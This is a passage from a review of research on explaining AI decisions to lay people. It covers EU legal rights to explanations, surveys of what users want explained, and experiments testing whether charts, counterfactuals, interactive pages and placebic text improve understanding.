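For all three apps, participants wanted to know how individual results came about. For the investment and mushroom apps, they also wanted to know who was behind them. When the mushroom app said "I don't recommend it" about eating a find, one participant asked whether the "I" was a neighbour who had scanned an encyclopaedia or a society for mushroom research. For the investment app, people asked about the business model and wanted assurance from a well-known bank or an independent certificate. Nobody asked who had made the music app. Participants would have tried it out or looked at other users' ratings, but they worried about what would happen to recordings of their voices.

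This makes it less likely that the pattern in Vienna came only from comparing different people. The apps still differed in ways other than risk, and a bad experience with a bank affected at least one participant's view of the investment app. The moderators also asked directly what each app needed to explain, which encourages people to list everything they might want. Werz and colleagues point out that people often say they care about privacy and then act as if they didn't.

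Questions about motives, such as "Why are they introducing this?", are hard to answer well. The employment system's official aims were to make counselling more efficient, make support more effective and prevent arbitrary decisions. Critics expected counsellors to rely too much on the scores, and feared that a model trained on past records would repeat past discrimination. A fair answer would have to include both accounts, and the agency may also have reasons that it doesn't publish.

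### What European law offers

In the European Union, people affected by automated decisions have some legal rights to an explanation. The most established comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian case has clarified it. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her this information, and a second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked what the firm must do.

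The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to the question bank's *What if* category. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a detailed description of every step isn't either, because neither is concise and intelligible.

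A company can't refuse to disclose information simply by calling it a trade secret. The company has to show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

Common explanation techniques may not meet this standard. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts who work on AI explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP charts and contrasting cases. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. A SHAP chart is therefore unlikely to help a customer who has lost a phone contract.

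The AI Act adds a separate right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's current text of *Article 86*, to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

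This could matter for a system like the Austrian one, in which a counsellor makes the final decision. State and colleagues explain that the GDPR's special safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output, although an introductory passage of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) refers to decisions based "mainly" on that output.

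It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on the wording it already applies. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most duties attached to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists systems used in employment under Annex III. For Annex III systems, the postponed rules apply only from 2 December 2027. Before then, a jobseeker relying on Article 86 might have to argue that a system is high-risk while the rules for deciding this are not in effect.

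The two rights cover only part of what the interviewees wanted to know:

| What interviewees asked about | Explanation required by C-203/22 | Explanation required by Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which features the system uses | Yes, which personal data and how | Probably, if they are main elements of the decision |
| How it would handle their own case | Yes, after a decision; possibly also what would have changed it | Yes, after a decision |
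| What part the counsellor still plays | Only as part of the procedure applied | Yes, through the system's role |
| How to appeal | The explanation must make a challenge possible | Not mentioned |
| Why the agency wants the system | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who is responsible, what it costs, whether it is right | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Much of the difference comes from timing, because both rights begin with a decision about one person, whereas the interviewees were deciding whether anyone should use the system at all. The law is therefore a better fit for the *Why* and *What if* questions, which the novice bank lacks, than for the questions about context that the bank added. Guidance from EU data protection authorities, which State and colleagues summarise, goes a little further and suggests, as good practice only, that organisations explain why they consider certain kinds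 of data. This is close to what the jobseekers and counsellors asked about features.

Both rights also depend on people asking for an explanation. People won't ask if they don't know that a system scored them, or if they have decided that objecting is pointless. The jobseeker who thought the employment system served only the agency's interests had also asked whether there was a right of appeal.

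## Surveys on whether people want explanations

A right to an explanation helps only people who want one enough to ask. Estimates of how many people that is vary with how researchers ask the question. Birdwatchers who used Merlin sounded much more curious in a survey than in interviews. Search engine users showed even less interest until an interviewer raised the subject.

### Search engines and everyday apps

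For *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024), Juneja, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 people without a technical background in September 2022. The interviewer asked participants about times they had questioned a search result, watched them search for something they had looked up before, and asked what further information would help. Participants wanted previews of web pages, fuller descriptions, pictures and signs that a source was credible. None of them asked for an explanation of the results, and the researchers suggest that people may not naturally look for one.

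That conclusion depends partly on vocabulary, because two participants needed an explanation but didn't call it that. One had wondered why a search for basketball players put a particular player first, which is a *Why* question in the bank's terms. The other assumed that a highly ranked site was trustworthy but didn't know how it got that rank.

The interviewer then defined a search explanation and showed examples. Two participants still struggled to grasp the idea. Yet all 12 had already rated, in a survey before the interview, how helpful such explanations would be for different kinds of search. These are their ratings for five of the six kinds:

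| Kind of search | Example | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear answer | The date of an election | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Open question | Fun things to do in Seattle | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Learning about a topic | The war in Ukraine | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Advice | How to bake a chocolate cake | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Finding a product or service | Where to buy a kayak | 2 | 4 | 6 |

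The interviews suggest that the stakes mattered more than the kind of search. One participant wanted to know why a site appeared when the search was about lowering blood pressure, but not when it was about baking a cake, even though both searches seek advice. Others said they never second-guessed everyday searches.

People also saw the least need for an explanation when a search engine shows a single answer at the top of the page, but such answers can be wrong. Juneja and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which Google answered a query about presidents in the Ku Klux Klan with a list of names, although there is no evidence that any president was a member. Someone who trusts such an answer may not want an explanation but still need one, or at least a warning.

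Google already offered explanations at the time, behind three dots next to each result, but none of the participants knew about them. When the interviewer opened the panel, many found the explanations too broad or too obvious. For instance, the panel could attribute a result to the searcher's location when that location was the whole United States. Most participants liked Google's option to remove a result or send feedback, and all 12 liked Bing's preview of the page, but neither feature explains how the search engine works. The participants mainly wanted help choosing a page and some control over what they saw.

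These interviews predate the chatbot answers that search engines now put above their results, but later research on everyday AI had similar findings. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective*, a Georgia Tech study that Lingqing Wang presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2025, found that people do not naturally accept explanations in their daily use of AI. Those who did want them imagined explanations that fitted their situation and helped them adopt a system and adapt to it, much as the birdwatchers wanted help getting better results from their app. The study treats "non-use", or deciding to do without explanations, as a choice that designers should support, and discusses other ways of handling ambiguity when people use AI.

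This advice is sensible for a music app or a recipe search, where people lose little by skipping the explanation. It is riskier for decision subjects. A jobseeker may decline an explanation because they believe that asking will change nothing, and a survey that recorded only "not interested" would group them with someone looking up a cake recipe.

### How much detail, and in what form

In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between what people know about software without AI and how much explanation they want. In February 2024, 58 people took short quizzes about office programs and web browsers and chose among five levels of detail, each shown with an example. The middle level was the most popular, chosen by 29 of 53 people for office programs and 23 of 57 for browsers.

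Quiz results were almost unrelated to the level people chose, with a correlation of −0.07 for office programs and −0.03 for browsers (0 means no relation, and −1 or 1 a perfect one). The browser figure is weak evidence, and less informative than the office one, because at least half the participants reached the top knowledge level, which left little variation to compare. People who knew more about office programs did tend to prefer simpler *forms* of explanation, such as a short text instead of a video (−0.49).

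Short text was the most popular form of explanation for both kinds of software. But participants were choosing in the abstract and, as Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge, may have lacked the context to choose well. Someone who has just lost a document may want more help than they would ask for in a survey. Nearly half the participants were students, and the researchers recruited through personal contacts and social media.

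Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, gave people something more concrete to choose between. They surveyed 40 German dairy farmers, who are domain experts, and interviewed eight of them. The farmers read three invented assessments by a digital system, about feeding, breeding and animal health, such as a warning that a cow had an infected udder. For each, they picked one of five explanations of the assessment and one of five explanations of what would happen to their data. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to sort the farmers into five profiles:

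| Profile | Farmers | Explanation of the advice | Explanation of data use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree power-user | 5 | Detailed | Little, because they trust the provider |
| Detail-oriented privacy-sceptic | 10 | Detailed | Full |
| Minimalist | 7 | Short | Short |
| Pragmatist | 8 | Enough to act on | Basic |
| Selective privacy-sceptic | 10 | Moderate where they feel unsure, none where they feel confident | Full |

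A single setting for "more" or "less" explanation would suit few of these farmers. The power-users wanted a lot of detail about the advice and little about their data. The selective sceptics cared a great deal about their data but wanted no explanation of feeding, which they felt they understood. Farmers' knowledge of the task may therefore affect what they want explained, even if their knowledge of the software doesn't, and a quiz about menus and buttons wouldn't measure it.

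The profiles are only rough. The smallest is based on five people, and the algorithm would have divided the farmers into groups whether or not distinct types exist. Girmay and colleagues also looked for links between eight characteristics, such as age, and the six choices each farmer made. Of the 48 pairs, seven showed a significant link, compared with the two or three that would appear significant by chance. One of the seven was a tendency for farmers who had used digital systems for longer to want more technical detail about feeding.

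People who have tried several forms of explanation don't agree on a favourite. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications with the help of an AI and commented on its explanations. Eleven called the similar examples easy to understand or quick to compare, and 11 complained that they lacked detail and were hard to trust fully. Opinions on rules were also split, with 12 participants finding them useful and 12 feeling that the reasoning behind them was missing. One participant liked counterfactual explanations because the list of changes showed which attributes mattered most. Feature-importance explanations are meant to show exactly that, so people who prefer one form may have a question that another form would answer more directly.

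### A proposed tool and its explanations

A survey about a system that doesn't exist yet can also mix opinions of the system with opinions of its explanations. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people about a proposed tool that would analyse patients' online reviews of doctors and hospitals and show why it classed each review as positive or negative. Of the respondents, 82% agreed that the tool would save time, a prediction they could also have made about a tool that explained nothing. The same proportion thought that explanations would increase their trust.

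The survey also had open questions about what would attract people to the tool or put them off. The answers make the demand for explanations look much smaller:

| Response | Share | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| The tool would save time | 82% | Agreement with a statement about the tool |
| It is important to understand why the tool classes a review as it does | 84% | Rating of a statement about explanations |
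| Explanations would increase trust | 82% | Rating of a statement about explanations |
| Clear explanations or transparency would attract me | 13% | Respondents' own words |
| Opacity or overly technical explanations would put me off | 7% | Respondents' own words |

The ratings probably overstate demand for explanations, because people can agree that explanations matter without giving anything up. The figures from open questions are probably too low, since people tend to write down one or two things and stop, even if they would also welcome an explanation. The open answers are more useful for setting priorities because they show what comes to mind first. Ease of use attracted 30% of respondents, and inaccurate results would deter 30% (some people may be in both groups).

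When asked what form an explanation should take, 45% of respondents wanted text combined with visuals or keywords, 27% text alone, 20% highlighted keywords and 8% graphs alone. Together with the popularity of short text among software users, this is a reason to put a SHAP chart into words before showing it to non-experts. But the respondents were not typical patients, as 95% had a degree and 70% described their knowledge of AI as intermediate or advanced. Most had never used anything like the proposed tool, so the trust they expected to have in it is weak evidence of whether they would trust it in use, or whether they should.

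### The doubtful appeal of contrast

Surveys have also tested researchers' frequent advice to designers to make explanations contrastive. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines contrastivity as how far an explanation's reasons distinguish the result from other possible results. "You were refused because of your debt" is less contrastive than "Applicants with your income and half your debt get the loan." Since many *Why* questions are really *Why not* questions, the second explanation should suit people better.

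*"Good" XAI Design* (Wang, Liu and Goel, 2025) studied how properties that experts recommend for explanations affect members of the public. A news item from AI-ALOE, a US research institute for AI in adult education, reported that contrastivity often had negative effects on the 87 people who saw explanations in everyday scenarios. The news item mistakenly attributed this result to *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios*, another CHI 2025 paper with the same first presenter.

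The paper is also more cautious than the news item. According to *"Good" XAI Design*, the 87 participants valued comprehensibility most, and contrastivity "may have overall negative effects". The paper describes the work as a formative study, meaning early research to guide later design, and it appeared in the conference's extended abstracts. The finding is a reason to test contrastive explanations before adopting them, but not enough evidence to drop them.

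Lin, Alikhani and Cheon (2025) reached a milder conclusion after comparing six explanations that differed in how they drew a contrast and how much information they selected. People did not generally prefer contrastive explanations or find them the easiest to understand. This result does not show that contrastive explanations do harm, so the two studies agree only that they are not a safe default.

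One possible reason is the choice of foil, the alternative that an explanation compares the result with. An applicant who wonders why her neighbour got a loan gains little from a comparison with the average successful applicant, and someone who expected the result may have no alternative in mind. In either case, the comparison just adds to what they have to read. If this is right, contrastive explanations should do better when people can name the alternative themselves, which a survey with ready-made explanations doesn't allow.

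Explanations can be useful even when people don't prefer them, and a preference survey would not show this. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on programs that choose actions according to stored beliefs, desires and intentions, treats what people prefer and what works as separate questions. It cites research on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations gave people no better understanding than ordinary *Why* explanations but made them significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

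Preference studies can leave out accuracy too. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people compared causal and counterfactual explanations of six confusing smart-home events, of the kind that might happen when an automatic rule switches something off. Before each event, the researchers reminded them that the explanations were correct. This kept doubts about accuracy from affecting which form they preferred, but people at home get no such assurance and can seldom tell from the wording alone whether an explanation matches what the system did.

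### High marks from novices

Even people who have used an explanation may not be able to judge it. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) studied DashAI, a program that lets people train models through menus instead of writing code. Ten machine-learning novices and ten experts used it to produce three kinds of explanation: a partial dependence plot, a SHAP chart, and a ranking of features by how much worse the model became when the program shuffled each feature's values. Between 80% and 100% of participants succeeded at each task.

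Afterwards they filled in Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. Its eight items are set out here in paraphrase, with the median rating from all 20 people, where 5 is the highest:

| Subject of the item | Statement to rate | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | I understand from the explanation how the software works | 4 |
| Satisfaction | The explanation is satisfying | 4 |
| Detail | It has enough detail | 4 |
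| Completeness | It seems complete | 4 |
| Usability | It tells me how to use the software | 4 |
| Usefulness | It is useful for my goals | 5 |
| Accuracy | It shows me how accurate the software is | 5 |
| Trust | It lets me judge when to trust the software and when not to | 4 |

Novices gave higher ratings than experts, who were more critical of the detail and completeness. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues also write that the explanations "improved" people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the system, but the study can't show an improvement because everyone received explanations and the paper reports no ratings from before they saw them.

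The top mark for accuracy is odd because the item, in Hoffman and colleagues' wording, concerns whether an explanation shows how accurate the *software* is, and none of the three explanations directly shows how often the model is right. If DashAI's users rated that statement, many credited the explanations with information that wasn't there. They may have been thinking of the accuracy figures elsewhere in the program, or they may have liked the explanations and rated everything high. Ratings were reasonably consistent across the scale's items, but a general good impression would produce the same pattern.

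There are reasons to believe what the novices reported. Abarca and colleagues think experts want depth so that they can find faults in a model, while novices look for transparency and reassurance. The same explanation can be complete enough for one purpose and not detailed enough for the other. Most participants also completed the tasks successfully, but the published success rates combine novices with experts, so it is unclear whether the novices read the charts as well as the experts did.

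The other reading is that novices couldn't see what was missing. You can't judge whether an explanation is complete without knowing what it could have included, and someone who has never heard that SHAP ignores cause and effect won't notice that a warning about it is missing. Other evidence favours this reading. In the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues, hardly anyone claimed expertise in the subject, and people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones that led to fewer errors. The same paper cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, who consider satisfaction ratings more useful from experts than from lay people.

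A third possibility is that people who start out trusting the system give higher marks to whatever it shows them. In a separate questionnaire, DashAI's novices also tended to trust the system more readily, though the questionnaire's items were not very consistent with one another. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found in *The Who in XAI* that people with an AI background put unwarranted faith in numbers, as did people without one, but for different reasons.

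*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that when people were shown visualisations of biased models, those who understood more trusted the model less. A team that picks the visualisation with the highest trust ratings could therefore pick the one that makes the bias hardest to see.

The DashAI study can't show which reading is right, but a test with known answers could. Chromik and colleagues, whose work Shymanski and colleagues also summarise, found that explanations of individual results gave people an illusion of understanding, especially if they didn't know the field. People rated their own understanding lower after taking a test.

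## Experiments on understanding

A test of what people learn from an explanation has to separate it from what they already believed. If you ask whether better grades would help a university applicant, most people will say yes, even if they have understood nothing about the admissions algorithm. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore hid the names of some features so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Participants had to judge, for example, whether raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would improve an applicant's chances.

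### Letting people change the inputs

Cheng and colleagues ran their experiment in August 2018 with 199 people in the United States, recruited through the paid-task site Mechanical Turk. About 70% of them said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The algorithm in the experiment used 15 features to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. It was a weighted sum, like the invented loan formula but longer.

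Each participant got one of five web pages. The simplest only listed the features. Two others showed how the algorithm worked, using a bar chart of how the weighted features added up to the decision, which roughly answers *Why*. Two pages, one with the chart and one without, let people change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, which answers *What if*. The other two had fixed profiles to browse instead.

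The quiz had 12 questions, with a bonus for right answers. Besides judging the unnamed features, participants had to choose which change would help an applicant most and predict the algorithm's decisions. The averages below come from adding the published effects to the control group's results:

| Page | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
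| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profile with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Being able to change the inputs helped people answer about 1.6 more questions correctly on average. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of two, apparently because they counted the control group among the people with fixed pages. They also write that all four explanations led to better scores than the control page, but by their own figures the gain from fixed profiles alone could be due to chance. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

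Perceived understanding rose clearly only on the adjustable pages, and by less than a point. The bar chart improved scores without making people feel they understood more, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the algorithm was. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but scored no better. Those with a degree answered about one more question correctly, though they didn't rate their understanding any higher. Trust in the algorithm was the same on all five pages. Some participants disliked the idea of a machine deciding who gets a place, and seeing more of how it worked didn't change that.

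People also spent about twice as long on the adjustable pages as on the control page, and some of the benefit may come from the extra time. The paper's description of the timing suggests that people still had the page open during the quiz. If so, anyone with an adjustable page could enter a case and read off the answer, and the score would partly measure how well they looked things up.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 study in which Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared *Why*, *Why not*, *How to* and *What if* explanations of a decision tree. *Why* explanations gave the best understanding. In the admissions study, however, the page that answered only *What if* did better than the one that answered only *Why*. The best category to answer may therefore depend on the model and on whether people can choose their own what-ifs.

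### Exploring a car insurance price

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, also expected exploration to help. (Clara Bove also led the 2024 review of failed explanations.) They ran a laboratory study and analysed results from 80 volunteers aged 18 to 35 who knew little about AI or insurance. Participants had to advise Marianne, a fictional 43-year-old, about the insurance price a model had calculated for a car that she and her daughter drive.

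Everyone saw SHAP explanations on cards, one for each feature, showing how much it raised or lowered the price. Some participants also got background information: an introduction to how the model worked, an insurance expert's note on each feature, and a card stating that the model ignored gender. Others could sort the cards, for instance to put the things Marianne could change at the top, and see what the price would be with a different car. A fourth group got the background information and could also explore the explanations in these ways.

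While using the interface, participants marked 22 statements as true, false or "I don't know". Afterwards they filled in a version of Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

| Interface | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP cards only | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| Cards and exploration | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Cards and background | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| Cards, background and exploration | 15.1 | 4.8 |

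Exploration made people more satisfied but had no measurable effect on their scores. Background information raised satisfaction more than exploration did, and may have raised scores by about one question (p = 0.06).

Bove and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of the admissions study because of the industry they chose. People often think of insurers as secretive, so participants may have expected little openness and been pleased with any they got. That could explain their satisfaction, but not why exploration failed to improve their scores. The contrast in satisfaction is also weaker than it looks. Bove and colleagues write that interaction did not increase satisfaction in the admissions study, but Cheng and colleagues measured trust in that study, and participants' ratings of their own understanding did go up.

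The smaller sample is not a good explanation either. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that exploration added at most about 0.8 of a correct answer. A benefit as large as the one in the admissions study would have been about three more correct answers out of 22, and 80 people were enough to detect that.

Differences in the designs seem more likely to matter. The admissions page let people change several features together and see how they combined, while the insurance page showed alternatives for one feature at a time, with the prices calculated in advance. The admissions quiz also tested whether people could predict decisions about other applicants, which they can learn by experimenting. The insurance statements were about which features affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effect would be the same for someone else. The SHAP cards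 already gave much of this information, and people who had only the cards got 65% right. Knowing the price for another car wouldn't have helped them much.

Later work gives some support to both studies. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bove's group in which showing several counterfactual examples improved both measured understanding and satisfaction. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025), however, points out that people who explore without guidance may never find what they need, and that the order in which they see explanations affects how they interpret them.

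### Charts, text or both

In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) gave lay users and experts visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well. Designers often use charts for lay users because they assume pictures are easier to understand. This result counts against that assumption, and against choosing a format by surveying users' preferences.

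The same researchers then built a hybrid that combined the chart with text. Lay users understood it better than the chart alone and found it no harder to use. This result suggests that a team can keep the chart people prefer and add text that stops them from misreading it. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues later applied the idea to health recommendations in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, again comparing visual, textual and combined versions.

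How an explanation is displayed can matter as much as the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations of a tool that estimates cancer risk and found that the format often made more difference than the content.

In *Impact of Explanation Technique and Representation on Users' Comprehension and Confidence in Explainable AI*, Delaunay, Galárraga and colleagues (2025) compared feature importance, rules and counterfactuals in two fields of use, presenting each as a graphic and as text. The technique mainly affected how well people understood, while the format mainly affected how confident they were. A team that picks a display by asking people how sure they feel could therefore end up with users who are more confident but understand no more.

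Different charts of the same SHAP numbers can also vary in clarity. A bar chart gives each feature a bar. A waterfall plot stacks the contributions step by step from a starting value to the final result, and a force plot sets them against each other along a line. Both plots also show that the contributions add up to the result. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested such charts with 546 people. Participants did equally well on a quiz with bar charts and waterfall plots, and seemed to do worse with force plots. The extra information in the more elaborate charts did not visibly improve understanding.

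### Seeing more in an explanation than it contains

Xuan and colleagues tested people on what an explanation left out as well as what it covered, which most quizzes don't do. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, another site for paid online studies, and 79% of them had no or almost no knowledge of machine learning. The study used an invented home health service that classed people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease based on seven features, such as glucose, blood pressure and BMI (body mass index).

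About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression model. Everyone saw four types of explanation, each about a different disease and a different person. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be completely accurate, so any mistake came from the reader or the presentation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to judge one statement true or false but not the other, for which the right answer was always "cannot infer".

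The bar chart of feature importance shows how the second kind of statement worked. Its bars ranked the seven features by how much they mattered to the model overall, as stated in a note above the chart. One statement was that, according to the model, raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart doesn't show whether this is true, because for logistic regression the researchers had made the bars from the size of each weight and dropped the plus or minus sign. A feature that raises the risk would have the same length of bar as one that lowers it equally strongly. The SHAP figures for the refused loan applicant do have signs, so she can see whether each feature raised or lowered her score.

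The table shows how many people judged each kind of statement correctly. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's regression results, and the rest come directly from the paper.

| Type of explanation | What people saw | Right about what it covered | Right that it left the other point open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Bars ranking all the features | 68% | about 20% |
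| Decision surface | A map of how the prediction changes as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | A sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the result | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | The tree, or the equation with its weights | 50% | about 27% |

With the feature-importance chart, about four in five people gave an answer that was wrong or that the chart could not support. Someone guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time.

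The other forms led to similar mistakes. In one counterfactual, a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Many participants inferred that these were the two most influential features. But a search for the smallest change can pick features that have little influence, as it might with the loan applicant's years in her job. People who saw the decision tree tended to assume that the feature at the top mattered most, which isn't necessarily true.

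Confidence was a poor guide to these errors. When the explanation covered a point, people who got it right were more confident than those who got it wrong. When it didn't, people who noticed the omission were less confident than those who read something into the explanation, and this difference was clear for feature importance and for the model itself. The two forms that participants rated easiest to understand, feature importance and the decision surface, had the best scores on what they covered and the worst on what they left out.

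Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. This pattern appears when comparing the four forms of explanation, which is a small number, but not when comparing participants. Participants who understood more of what the explanations covered were no worse at noticing the gaps, and people with more education did better on both. So a clearer explanation need not make readers careless, and the over-interpretation seems to come from something about these particular forms.

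Two features of the test may have exaggerated the problem. People expect quiz questions to have answers, which may be why participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct for half the statements. Many people have also heard that a high BMI goes with diabetes, and may have answered from general knowledge without misreading the bars. Hiding the feature names, as in the admissions quiz, would have shown how much of the error came from the chart.

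The statements also varied between forms of explanation, which makes the forms hard to compare. In the decision-tree half of the study, however, the decision surface and the counterfactual came with the same unanswerable statement, about the two most influential features. Across both halves, people were noticeably better at rejecting it after reading the counterfactual sentence than after seeing the decision-surface map. This makes it less likely that the wording alone produced the differences.

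Xuan and colleagues doubt that telling people what an explanation leaves out would be enough to prevent false inferences, because the list of omissions is endless and nobody knows whether readers would apply it. They suggest pairing explanations so that each supplies information the other lacks. For example, people who see a counterfactual together with a chart of feature importance don't have to guess which features matter most. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* develops this idea into a guided sequence of explanations. The 200-person study did not test such pairs, and a chart added to prevent one false inference could cause another. Researchers have also built a chatbot that corrects misreadings as they occur.

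### Reasons that carry no information

People can also feel informed by an explanation that contains no information. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept an uninformative excuse as long as the inconvenience was small. Shymanski and colleagues cite this work and describe a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, in which both real and placebic explanations increased people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices.

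Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment, published in December 2025, tested whether people learn anything from such text. For a couple with short expected lifespans, the placebic version told participants that income, age and lifespan "work together to determine the best times to file". The informative version told them that the couple should claim early to collect payments for more years, which is a rule people can apply to the next case.

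People who had read informative explanations made smaller errors than the placebic group but were no more satisfied with the AI agent. This is the full comparison, with 63 people in each of the three groups:

| Outcome | Informative against placebic | Informative against none | Placebic against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in years | Lower (p = 0.003) | Not clearly lower (p = 0.07) | Equivalent |
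| Accuracy bonus | Higher (p = 0.008) | Higher (p = 0.04) | Equivalent |
| Satisfaction with the practice | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | Equivalent | Not asked | Not asked |
| How much the explanations helped, in people's own view | No clear difference (p = 0.09) | Not asked | Not asked |

"Equivalent" means that any difference was reliably smaller than a margin the researchers had set, such as half a year of error or half a point on the seven-point scale.

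The two performance measures give different results for the informative group's lead over the group without explanations because they score large errors differently. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so a miss of four years earned the same as a miss of eight. Informative explanations seem to have increased the number of exact and nearly exact choices more reliably than they prevented very bad ones.

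The ratings reflected how informative the explanations were slightly more than the headline result suggests. Only one of the three statements about satisfaction with the agent mentioned its explanations, and the other two were about whether people had enjoyed working with it. On statements about whether the explanations had helped, informative explanations were rated higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

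People with smaller errors were also more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32). They gave these ratings after a test that had shown them their error and bonus on every case, so they may have judged the explanations by their own test results. That is hard to do in ordinary life, where a refused applicant seldom finds out whether she has understood the reason.

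Shymanski and colleagues had run a similar comparison with chess puzzles, where people who read informative explanations also did better than those who read placebic ones. The result is more credible because it appeared in two different tasks, although neither experiment tested what people had learned about the AI itself.

### From a paid quiz to real use

The best evidence here favours letting people change the inputs when they need to predict what a system will do, but it comes from one experiment with one simple algorithm. A chart of how the features add up helped somewhat less. Background information may help people interpret SHAP, and adding text to a chart reduced misreadings by lay users. A designer who relied on people's ratings would have made different choices. People preferred exploration in the insurance study and charts without text in Szymanski's study, and their ratings did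 not distinguish useful pension advice from filler.

All of these tests were short. The admissions study took about 20 minutes on average and the 200-person study about 13, including roughly three minutes on each explanation. Participants took the quiz during the session or straight after it, so the studies didn't measure what they remembered a week later. An applicant who wants to improve her chances next year would need to remember the explanation for much longer.

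Paid participants also look at explanations that other people would skip. Bove and colleagues excluded nine of their 91 recruits because they had answered the questions without interacting with the interface, even with a moderator present. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of what people can learn from the explanations. But when a company puts an explanation on its website, the people who ignore it are part of the result, and their share is probably larger than one in ten.

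Another drawback of online panels is that participants may already be used to AI explanations. In the 200-person study, 75 participants had taken part in similar experiments on explaining AI. They were probably more practised at reading explanations than a bank customer seeing a SHAP chart for the first time.

The models were also unusually easy to explain. They included a weighted sum, a small decision tree and a pension calculator, and their explanations could be exactly right. An explanation of a neural network would be approximate, so people could be misled by its errors as well as by misreading it. None of these experiments tested how well people understand a chatbot's explanation of its own answers. A good quiz score also would not show whether people follow an AI's advice only when it is right.

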